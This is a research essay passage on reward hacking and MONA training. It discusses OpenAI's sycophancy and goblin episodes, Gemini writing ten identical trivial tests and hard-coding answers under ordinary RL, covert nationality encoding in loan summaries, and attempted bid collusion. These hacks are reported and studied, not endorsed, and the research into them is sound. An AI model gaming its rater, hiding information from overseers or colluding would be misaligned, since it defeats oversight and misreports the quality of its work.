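Some of that extra reward also came from people. Users liked the flattery in single replies, while testers who spent longer with the model found it off-putting. The testers were also experts who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour well. But users give thumbs-up ratings to single replies, and one warm reply is rarely alarming.

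One correct hunch is weak evidence that the testers' intuition is reliable, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. The newsletter Interconnects remarked of this episode that "weird models are common" in AI development and that it can be very hard to pin down what is off. If most new versions feel slightly wrong to somebody, the false alarm rate is high and the feeling is little help in identifying the bad ones.

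People also tend to judge a new version against the previous one, so a gradual drift may never feel weird at any step. OpenAI went back to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Wong and colleagues list this habit as a reward hack, alongside sycophancy.

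Users were among the first to notice a problem with GPT-5.1. After its release in November 2025, they complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

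The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a cause. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

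In this case the reward favoured the odd behaviour from the start, so there was no low rating to outweigh. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced the scores, so the case can't count as evidence about human raters. Either could plausibly have approved, though, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, and every goblin visibly fitted them. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and "even charming". The weird part was how many there were, which a rater comparing two answers to one question could not have seen.

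People's impressions did eventually affect training, but only after the habit had spread. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then the models mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from the Nerdy training and was reinforced by reusing the models' own outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed it mentioning goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction discouraging this.

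Flattery and goblins are both single-step hacks, so neither case refutes Lindner's claim about set-up steps. They are stronger evidence against the general hope that raters will mark down whatever seems off. In both cases people noticed a pattern across many outputs, but the reward scored each output individually. A rater who saw fifty answers from the same model side by side might have marked the goblins down.

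### The cost of penalising unfamiliar strategies

If raters marked down everything that struck them as weird, they would also mark down some good work. These mistakes would be systematic, because they would fall on strategies that are good for reasons the raters don't know. Training would then remove unfamiliar honest strategies, which may include the best ones.

The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to use only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who was there. He recalls that some players thought the person placing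 AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this example was less damaging to MONA than it sounds. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo moved, and when he came back he thought hard about the move rather than treating it as foolish. The commentators called it unusual but, in Filan's view, seemed to "kind of get it" once they had seen it.

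Dharna and colleagues also describe a case where understanding came more slowly. Marc Lanctot watched the game in DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who knew Go well was explaining the moves. The colleague paused at Move 37 and struggled to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it, and the room was unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold.

Filan also conceded that the experts saw that the move wasn't a blunder without seeing why it was the best one. This is a serious concession for training, because a rater who saw only that much would score Move 37 about the same as several conventional moves, or slightly lower. Training would make the move more common only if the rater saw that it was better.

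Better raters would help. Filan thought that a top professional in 2016 might have rated the move highly, though a strong amateur would not. Lindner suggested having a team of experts debate it. Filan said that some new opening moves found by Go programs look bad until one plays on for about ten moves, a short stretch of a game that typically lasts 200.

But understanding a strategy doesn't always make experts comfortable with it. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program from Meta that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, it built a navy and gambled that France would not attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks experienced players could probably improve their average results by copying this opening, but he still won't play it in full because it feels too committed.

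Experts can also be wrong for a good reason. In poker, players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or so. Top players had long dismissed such bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them at the wrong moments. A rater who marked down huge bets would have misjudged Libratus, even though the same rule would have been right for most people who bet that way.

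All of these examples come from games, where winning shows whether a strange strategy was good. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or an exploitation of the error, and they don't think people can reliably tell which. This makes it easier to justify giving up the occasional discovery. Even so, in 2025 they did not recommend accepting that loss for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems posed limited risks.

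One remedy is to let the model explain an unusual action before the rater scores it. This would save some good strategies, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation helps a hack as much as a good strategy. Developers can also avoid using raters and keep the trained model close to its starting point, which in effect automatically penalises unexpected behaviour. Millidge expects this to work but to reduce performance, with the loss growing as models become more capable and need tighter limits.

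### Filan's Go experiment

Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much would be lost in practice. It would reward a program like AlphaGo according to the judgement of a player of about 5-dan amateur strength, which is good but far below professional level, instead of the results of its games. A Go program of that strength could stand in for the human and estimate how promising each move is, perhaps after looking a few moves ahead. The experiment would test how far the trained program could surpass its rater.

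Lindner called this a great proposal. He expected the program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still become significantly superhuman with a good enough reward signal, because people are much better at evaluating moves than inventing them. He did not think DeepMind should run the experiment then, but both men thought someone else could, since open-source versions of AlphaGo exist.

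Nobody appears to have published the result of Filan's experiment. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses similar materials but addresses a different question. It describes a language model trained to play Go with rewards for choosing moves that KataGo, a very strong Go program, ranks highly, and for predicting KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning. KataGo is an expert rater, but Filan's experiment needs a rater that the learner can surpass.

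Filan presented his proposal as a test of how much ability MONA gives up, but it could also test rough judgement. A 5-dan amateur overrates some moves, and a program trained on the amateur's approval might learn to play those moves. Its results against other programs would show this, because the amateur doesn't decide who wins.

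## Rating single steps and rewarding whole outcomes

A rater may notice that the first step of a hack is odd, give it a low score and still fail to discourage it, because ordinary RL also credits the step with the rewards that follow.

### How later reward outweighs a low rating

In another invented version of the test-writing task, the rater scores thorough, honest tests at 0.8 and trivial tests at 0.6. Honest tests are harder to pass, so code written after them earns 0.5, while code written after trivial tests earns 1.0.

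| | Rating of the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit to the tests under ordinary RL | Credit to the tests under step-by-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL makes the trivial tests more common, even though the rater prefers the honest ones. Step-by-step training makes the trivial tests less common, and would do so even if the ratings were much closer together.

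One possible fix is to keep ordinary RL and weight the rating more heavily, by a factor of more than 2.5 in this example. Discounting later rewards would also work, but only with a γ below 0.4, which would reduce the credit for honest preparation too, such as reading a program's documentation before changing it. Both fixes require designers to know roughly how much reward the hack brings, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the hack. Weighting the rating more heavily also increases the reward for exploiting the rater's blind spots.

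Longer tasks make the problem worse, because the rater scores a set-up step only once but the step can raise the reward for many later steps. If switching off a safety check adds 0.05 to each of the next 40 rewards, it adds 2.0 in total without discounting, which is more than any rating between 0 and 1 can offset.

### The objectives of ordinary RL and MONA

Ordinary RL trains each action on G_t, the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. Myopic optimisation drops the later rewards, which is the same as setting γ to zero. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) then puts the rater's approval in their place. In state s_i, it trains the policy towards the action a that maximises

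r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a)

Here r_I is the reward the action earns immediately, and r_A is approval, the rater's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Approval is necessary because many useful steps earn no immediate reward. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that a fully myopic program without approval did not learn to solve the task.

Both methods can therefore reward preparation, but for different reasons. Ordinary RL credits a step if it led to reward, whether or not anyone understands why, while MONA credits a step if the rater expects it to help. Under MONA, a set-up step whose purpose the rater doesn't see gets no credit for the high reward it makes possible.

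The change to the training procedure is small. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if the reward doesn't already include it, and run the usual update on these shorter episodes.

Rating every step, commonly called process supervision, does not have this effect by itself. Lindner told Filan that people now typically use the term to mean rewarding each step and still optimising the sum of the rewards. The trivial tests win in that column of the invented example. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such training favours a process that both looks good and leads to a high outcome reward, which can include a well-disguised hack. RLHF for chatbots usually trains on the rating of a single response, so Lindner considers it "kind of MONA already".

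As a middle course, training can credit each step with only the next few rewards. This tends to improve performance, but it allows any hack that pays off within that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues built versions of Camera Dropbox in which a program had to move one, two or three boxes to block the camera. Hacks that needed more boxes appeared only at longer horizons. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

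### Which rewards the model has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the two methods as a theorem about "control incentives". A model has a control incentive over some quantity if changing that quantity could raise the score that training assigns to the current action. The theorem says:

- Under ordinary RL, the model has a control incentive over the current state and reward and over every later state and reward in the episode.
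- Under MONA, it has a control incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. It relies on an earlier result that a control incentive over X exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to something that counts towards the score. Under ordinary RL, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the last reward. All of those rewards count, so there is a control incentive over everything along the chain. Under MONA, the action has the same physical effects, but later rewards don't count towards its score, so the chains that create incentives end at the immediate reward and the approval.

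In the test-writing example, a trivial test still makes the next step easier under MONA, and the model may even represent that fact internally. But the easier next step doesn't lead training to strengthen the habit of writing trivial tests.

MONA's reward still includes the rater's approval, so an agent can earn reward by misleading the rater about how useful a step is. The theorem also assumes that approval is a forecast made without using what happened later.

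The theorem also does not rule out multi-step hacks. A set-up step may get a high rating for an unrelated reason, and the model can then find the rest of the hack by chance. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, and think it highly unlikely that a myopic system would find and exploit a long hack this way. This is a judgement about how often such coincidences happen, which the theorem does not address.

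The incentives under ordinary RL don't guarantee hacking either. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe an experiment in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each model had the higher spending limit in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at a very low price. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach this collusion. The models tried it, sometimes by hinting at their limits in messages or encoding them in their opening bids, and earned more by doing so. But they settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame problems with the learning set-up.

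### The test-driven development experiment

The main evidence on rough ratings comes from a task that Farquhar and colleagues call test-driven development. It represents situations in which people can evaluate only part of a system's work and rely on the system to evaluate the rest. They trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on the task, which has two steps. In the first, the model read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. In the second, it saw the problem and its own tests and wrote a program.

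The problems came from a public set of basic Python exercises, which the researchers cleaned and extended using a larger Gemini model. They used 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The Gemini model being trained was already good at such exercises. To leave room for improvement, they prompted it to behave as "a bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution. They believe that this prompt subtly influenced what the model tried during training.

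A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash was instructed to rate the tests by checking whether each had a valid input and a correct expected output. A test earned 1 point for both, 0.3 for only one and 0 for neither, and the rating was the average. The scoring rules ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. The program then earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

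Ordinary RL and MONA used the same ratings and rewards, and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

Ordinary RL achieved a high observed reward, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training. MONA's programs did much better on those tests, though its observed reward was lower.

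The models' outputs show how the hack developed. At first, the tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and the programs contained obvious mistakes. For example, when asked for the smaller of two numbers, the model returned the larger.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods produced better programs, but the tests the two models wrote had already begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letters of each word in a string. The model trained with ordinary RL tested only single words and the empty string. The MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing just a space. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this difference may be an early sign of hacking that was not yet clearly visible in the training curves.

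After about 500 steps, the ordinary RL model was plainly hacking. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL model settled on a more general trick, repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

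So the same rater failed under ordinary RL but was good enough under MONA. This is the best experimental support for Lindner's claim, because it shows that a rating that ignores an important part of quality can be enough once later rewards stop competing with it. It also shows that the claim is unsafe without that condition, since adding this rater to an ordinary RL run would not have stopped the model from cheating, even with a rating for every step.

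Under ordinary RL, though, the rating had little influence on the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues gave the test-writing reward only a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, so the rating could change the total by at most 0.1, the value of passing one more test out of ten. If trivial tests raised the pass rate by more than ten percentage points, ordinary RL would favour them even if the rater gave them zero and gave the honest tests full marks. The experiment doesn't show how the same rater would have done with more weight. Under MONA, the weight affects how strongly the ratings train the first step, but not which tests get the higher reward.

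The researchers told the model to program badly but did not handicap the rater, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged in a discussion of the work that this made the rater stronger than the model. People who rate highly capable systems will often be weaker than the systems they rate. The researchers expected that a weaker rater would also cope, because checking whether one test is correct is quite easy, but they did not test this, and the experiment used no human raters.

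Finally, the failure of ordinary RL depended on the model writing the tests that determined its own reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes outcome-based training in which the model could write tests for its own use, but a hidden set of tests decided the reward. One task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model's program handled only the anonymous kind, and every test it wrote covered only that kind too. After training, the model began with the named example from the specification, then looked for cases that might prove its reading of the task wrong. Thorough tests helped the model find its mistakes and led to higher reward later. Because training credited the tests for that later reward, it encouraged good tests without anyone rating them, a benefit that MONA would have given up.

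### Filan's objection about starting habits

The experiment doesn't establish why the MONA model avoided trivial tests. MONA removes the extra reward for writing them, but that alone gives the model no incentive to write better ones. Filan objected that if trivial and better tests scored equally, only the model's starting habits would keep trivial ones rare. More generally, he said that if people rated the preparation for a serious hack as highly as normal work, he would have to "care a ton" about which things models were most likely to try first.

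Lindner suggested that the rater mildly preferred fuller tests, and also replied that both arms of the experiment used the same rater but only ordinary RL led to multi-step hacking. This comparison shows that the flow of later reward back to the tests caused the hacking under ordinary RL. It doesn't explain why the MONA model didn't hack, which could have been because of the rater's preference, the model's habits or both.

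Much therefore depends on the rater's supposed preference for fuller tests, but the written scoring rules left the rater little scope to apply it. Ten copies of one correct test should earn 1.0, the highest possible rating. A more ambitious set may well earn less, because difficult tests are easier to get wrong. In the capitalisation example, two of the MONA model's ten expected answers were incorrect, including "Helo WorlD" for "hello world", so the set would score 0.86 under the written rules.

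So a rater that looked only at correctness might favour trivial tests outright, rather than produce the tie that Filan and Lindner discussed, at least until the model could write difficult tests without mistakes. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in a system that rewards tests partly for being valid and partly for exposing faults in a program. They say that too much weight on validity encourages tests that are valid but trivial. Their validity check also rejects duplicate tests, which would have stopped the model from submitting one test ten times.

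*Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on a coding model, describes a less extreme case of the same weakness. During RL, the reward for test-writing depended on a check that some incomplete tests passed. In one case, the tests covered only one of the two places in a program that they should have covered. The apparent improvement in test-writing was therefore partly false.

There is some indirect evidence that Gemini's ratings departed from the written rules. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the model tried hacking strategies during training under both methods, but under MONA it didn't learn them. If those attempts had scored a perfect 1.0 while more ambitious tests lost points for mistakes, training should have made the hacking more common. The MONA model's tests also seem to have become broader during training, although only a few examples show this. The rater's instructions may have encouraged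 a preference for broader tests by describing the final score as "the overall quality and effectiveness of the provided test suite". A language model could easily take that as a reason to mark down ten identical tests. But the hacking attempts may have been too rare to matter, so Lindner's explanation is likely but not established.

A run that rewarded only correctness would help to settle this, but the team never tried one. It looks feasible, because every problem in the dataset came with a reference solution. A program could have run the model's tests against that solution and scored them only for correctness, not coverage. If MONA still led to thorough tests, the model's habits would be largely responsible. Trivial tests would instead show that the rater's mild preference was essential.

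### What happens when ratings tie

If the ratings did tie, Lindner expected the model's initial habits to persist. Research on a different problem gives this some support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why models forget fewer of their earlier skills when trained with RL than when trained on fixed examples. They found that when many policies solve a new task equally well, RL tends to arrive at one close to the original model. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

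Their explanation is that RL trains the model on its own outputs. Each update changes the probabilities of things the model already does, so there is little pressure towards a distant solution that scores no better. The researchers saw this tendency even with a simple reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting point. If trivial and thorough tests scored the same, this finding suggests that the model would keep writing roughly its original mix of the two.

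However, this protection is only as good as the original mixture. It also comes from the training process rather than the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an RL objective without a KL penalty does not refer to the starting model. Two policies with equal reward are therefore equally good by that objective, however far apart they are. If trivial tests had even a small advantage, such as fewer wrong answers, the objective would favour them.

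The advantage could even come from the second step, where the reward for the program includes a penalty for length. The same model writes the tests, so training it to write short programs might also make its tests shorter and simpler, although MONA never rewards short tests directly. Lindner accepted that trivial tests could probably take over if there were some reward for simplicity. Nobody has shown that the length penalty affected the tests in the experiment, but a run with tied ratings would be especially susceptible.

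The model's habits matter under ordinary RL too. In early versions of the test-writing task, the researchers found that the model was so disinclined to hack that it learned safe behaviour under both methods. So when a model trained with a rough rater doesn't hack, the reason may simply be that it never seriously tried to cheat.

MONA can remove a hack that a model has already learned when the ratings favour the intended behaviour. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed from scratch, with similar results in all three runs. The approval came from a program that already had access to the right behaviour, so it rated that behaviour clearly above the hack throughout. The result answers the worry that MONA only keeps a model from discovering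 hacks, but it doesn't help with Filan's case, in which the ratings contain no difference to learn from.

Lindner argued more broadly that exact ties are unrealistic, because the set-up steps a system finds by default will look worse to people than honest work. This is plausible for ten identical tests, which most programmers would mark down if they saw them together. It is less clear for tests that vary in unimportant ways and all avoid the one difficult case. The ordinary RL model's tests at 300 to 400 steps were already close to this. A hurried rater could easily think them thorough because they used nine different words, including "python" and "matplotlib", but they never used two words at once.

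### Hard-coded answers and the length penalty

MONA doesn't protect the second step, where the model can still hack in a single step by hard-coding the expected answers, with one branch for each test. Thorough tests don't prevent this, because the model can pass ten varied tests by writing ten branches.

A correct program can even score lower than one that returns stored answers. If two of the model's ten expected answers are wrong, the correct program passes only eight tests, while the one with stored answers passes all ten.

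As a countermeasure, Farquhar and colleagues used a length penalty, which took 0.002 from the reward for every character of code, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical programs. Suppose that a branch with a stored answer takes 40 characters. Ten branches then reduce the reward by 0.8, to 0.2. An honest program of 100 characters that passes eight tests gets more, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 300 characters, the honest program would also get only 0.2. The penalty therefore works best on problems with short solutions, so it suits basic Python exercises better than most professional programming.

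Under ordinary RL, the penalty also made the multi-step hack more attractive. If all ten tests are the same, a program needs only one stored answer. That takes about 35 characters and earns roughly 0.93, more than either the honest program or the ten branches. In the sorting example, returning the list unchanged instead of sorting it saves eight characters, worth 0.016. Because the rating of the tests had only a tenth of the weight, the rater would have had to score the trivial tests at least 0.16 lower to cancel that saving. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty probably made the hack particularly strong in this example.

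Lindner told Filan that hard-coded answers were more common under ordinary RL than under MONA "for some reason". The narrower tests are one possible explanation, since hard-coding answers to similar tests takes fewer branches and is therefore easier.

Under MONA, the penalty discouraged long lists of stored answers without directly rewarding easy tests. The researchers still had to recognise the hack and find a feature that usually distinguished it from honest work. They could do that because a long if-else statement is easy to spot in a short program.

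## How good the rating of each step must be

Under MONA, later rewards no longer count, so the rater's approval largely decides which early steps training makes more common. If approval is inaccurate, useful steps may score no higher than useless ones. If approval depends on actual outcomes, it can again reward the steps that lead to a hack. In the experiments so far, inaccurate approval has mostly made models less competent, while approval based on outcomes has brought hacking back.

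### Noisy approval in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues varied the accuracy of approval only in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where a program can push two blocks into a hole instead of one by first blocking a camera. The program has 50 moves. It earns 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for every move.

The researchers worked out the best play for an expert who wants exactly one block in the hole. The approval for a move was the reward this expert could expect to earn from the resulting position. Blocking the camera got no extra approval, because the expert wouldn't then push in a second block. The approval therefore resembles that of a rater who has never thought of the hack.

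The researchers then simulated worse raters by adding random numbers to the approval. In a very noisy version, the numbers had a standard deviation of 0.9, far larger than the differences the rater has to detect. A move towards the goal is worth only about 0.02 more than a move away from it, because it saves two moves at 0.01 each. If the errors on the two moves are independent, this rater prefers the better move about 51 times in 100.

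They also varied the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary RL). With exact approval, the program behaved as intended at a horizon of 1 and began to hack at longer horizons, first from the positions where the hack takes the fewest moves.

Noise made the program less reliable at the task when the horizon was short. A longer horizon made up for this, because a program that plans several moves ahead can consider the real reward for a block and rely less on the rater. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking. Lindner told Filan that the safe range was about 5 to 15 steps. More noise raised the bottom of that range but hardly moved the top, which depends on how long the hack takes to produce reward. Lindner had expected noise to do much more damage.

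This is encouraging, but the program compensated for a bad rater by looking further ahead, which also makes hacking possible. At a horizon of 1, where MONA gives the most protection, nothing compensates for the rater's mistakes.

Noise also did some harm. Farquhar and colleagues found that the program avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval, although without approval it needed a longer horizon to solve the task. They don't explain how the noise encouraged hacking. One possibility is that they added it to the approval values before the program planned its moves, so a lucky error stayed attached to the same position and became systematic, even though it was randomly generated. The program could then seek out that position, which might be one with the camera blocked.

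Filan objected that human mistakes have more structure than random noise. Lindner agreed that random noise is "pretty benign" and that systematic bias might be worse. He argued that dangerous hacks tend to be subtle, so even approval based on an expert who moves at random would probably not favour them. He left open whether some human bias rewards preparation for a hack, but he expected not, partly because he hoped that people would correct their biases when someone pointed them out. The grid world can't test this hope, because its rater never learns from its mistakes.

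### A rater trained on examples

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval with a learned rater in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The rater was two simple classifiers trained on recorded moves. One estimated the probability that a move led to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it led to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

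| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned rater | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The results for ordinary RL and exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and only the learned rater's result comes from new training. The learned rater's 0% hacking rate is much weaker evidence than the 0% for exact approval, because in roughly 88% of cases the program trained with it neither hacked nor did the intended task. That program's average score was −0.363, close to the −0.5 that a program gets for wandering around until its 50 moves run out.

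The small number of training steps explains a lot. At 50 moves per attempt, 1,536 steps allow only about 30 full-length attempts, and Heath's longest run had only 3,072 steps. The hack requires the program to block the camera and then push in two blocks, so a program that rarely manages to push in one will almost never hack, however the rater scores hacking. Heath makes the same point and adds that most settings had only one run.

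Longer training could have made the program competent or taught it to hack. A more informative test would start with a program that already hacks and see whether training with the learned rater can stop the hacking, as training with exact approval did.

Even a good result on that test would only partly support Lindner's claim. Heath's rater learned what to look for from labelled examples of the hack, whereas Lindner's raters are supposed to suppress hacking without knowing that a hack exists.

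### The loan task

In the loan task, where a model decides on applications using its own summaries of them, the rater penalised only references to nationality and ignored whether a summary was accurate, complete or useful.

Farquhar and colleagues marked each invented applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English, so that nationality was a perfect shortcut to the label.

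A decision that matches the label earns +1 and any other decision earns −1. A model that uses only income and expenses is right 70% of the time, so it can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model that also uses nationality can earn +1 every time.

MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary RL scored far higher than is possible without using nationality. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct answer the same. The reward dropped sharply under ordinary RL but hardly changed under MONA. The results were consistent across five runs of each method.

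The rough rater probably contributed little to this apparent success. Accidentally reversing the penalty had little effect, and the team later found that ordinary RL taught the model to pass on nationality covertly even without a penalty. The task is good evidence for not letting the reward for the decision flow back to the summary, but little evidence about how accurate a rater needs to be.

The task was also easy for a model with a poor rater. Filan asked why MONA's summaries were any good when nothing rewarded useful ones. Lindner replied that each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat almost everything. If the applications were long and the summaries had to be short, he would expect worse decisions and would want a rater to check that the summary included the relevant facts.

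Filan also wondered why nationality didn't leak by accident, since a summary might depend slightly on nationality and MONA does reward the second step for detecting this. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and thought that stronger training might still produce the hack. An accidental leak is also much more likely here, where it only has to reveal which of two nationalities applies, than in a hack that requires a long hidden message. MONA removes the first step's reward for hiding information, but the second step can still use any information that happens to be there.

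### Approval based on outcomes

People usually judge a plan better after seeing its results, so showing raters the results could improve their ratings. Farquhar and colleagues tested a cautious version of this idea in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training and made the loan decision. They used the reward from that decision as the approval for the summary.

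Hacking came back even though the model in training couldn't agree on a private code with the fixed copy, which never learned anything. Summaries that made an English applicant sound risky led the fixed copy to reject the application, which earned a reward, so training made such summaries more common. Changing the nationality on the applications changed the decisions.

Another comparison helps explain why a fixed copy offers so little protection. The researchers gave a fixed model the summaries written by the model trained with ordinary RL, then compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, the fixed model did almost as well as the trained one, so the hack needed no special coordination between the two steps. Later, the trained model's advantage grew because it had become better at decoding its own summaries.

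The fixed copy supplied a better forecast of the reward than most people could have made. Unfortunately, a better forecast of a flawed reward is also a better guide to hacking it. One of Farquhar and colleagues' theorems shows how far this can go. Suppose the approval for an action is V*(s′), the total future reward that the best possible policy would collect from the resulting state s′. MONA then chooses the action that maximises

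r_I(s, a) + E[V*(s′)]

This is the standard condition for an optimal policy in ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues present the result as proof that MONA with ideal approval can perform as well as any other method. But if V* is the optimal value under a flawed reward, the optimal policy is the hack. In Camera Dropbox, this kind of approval would give a position with the camera blocked a value of nearly 2, because it would include the expected reward for both blocks going in. The approval used in the experiment gave that position a value of no more than 1, because it was calculated as if an honest expert would take over.

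A companion theorem covers imperfect experts. If approval equals the reward that an expert would collect after taking over, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert from every starting point, because at each step it picks the best action assuming the expert will do the rest. A model can therefore surpass its rater without any outcome information, but the guarantee is only about reward, which may itself be flawed.

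Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly in order from safest to least safe:

| How the rater arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | They reject good plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the model carries on | They give no credit for benefits they can't foresee |
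| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that a hack produces it |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The model may steer them into completing a hack |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| Lets the model finish the task in reality | The method is now equivalent to ordinary RL |

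They expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they count the ratings in their main language model experiments as this type. They have not compared all six in a realistic setting.

### Raters who imagine the outcome

The table lists a rater's own prediction as fairly safe. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in 2020, well before the MONA experiments. He argued that a rater who makes a prediction has to imagine an outcome and judge it, and that an imagined outcome can fool the rater just as a real one can. Filan put this argument to Lindner.

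In Ngo's example, an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and a rater scores each one. The rater reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The imagined book contains propaganda in favour of AI, but the rater finds it persuasive or expects the book to sell well. The rater therefore gives the first paragraph a high score, and training reinforces the start of a manipulative plan even though the paragraph receives no credit for later rewards.

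Ngo also made a mathematical point. Let A(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. One can always construct an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ · max A(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Ordinary RL on R then values each action at exactly A(s, a), because the later rewards restore what the formula subtracts. Every system of approval therefore has an equivalent system of ordinary rewards that favours the same behaviour. Step-by-step training has no special safety of its own, and everything depends on what the approval contains.

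Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, accepted much of this but thought it missed the main benefit. People find it hard to write a reward without loopholes, and a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous strategy the best one, whereas a small mistake in approval usually just makes the system favor one action slightly too much. A rater who sees the system doing something outrageous to increase its score can disapprove of that action directly.

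Alex Turner, another safety researcher, added that a dangerous plan requires the rater to overrate many steps. For example, if a rater has a 10% chance of overrating each of three set-up steps, and the mistakes are independent, the rater will overrate all three only once in a thousand times. Ngo replied that the mistakes are not independent, because the rater judges every step by the same imagined outcome. If the rater is wrong about that outcome, they will overrate all three steps, so the probability is closer to one in ten.

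Ngo's reply seems right for raters who judge by imagining the outcome. It applies less to the rater in the coding experiment, which only had to check individual tests against written rules. A rater with limited foresight is harder to fool in this way, so rough judgement can sometimes be an advantage.

But such a rater can't teach the model much. Ngo argued that a rater has to foresee a plan in detail to reward the right early steps. To train a system to build a rocket, for example, the rater must know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later. Ngo thought that anyone who can predict a rocket in that much detail can probably also imagine a manipulative argument vividly enough to be persuaded by it, since engineering depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

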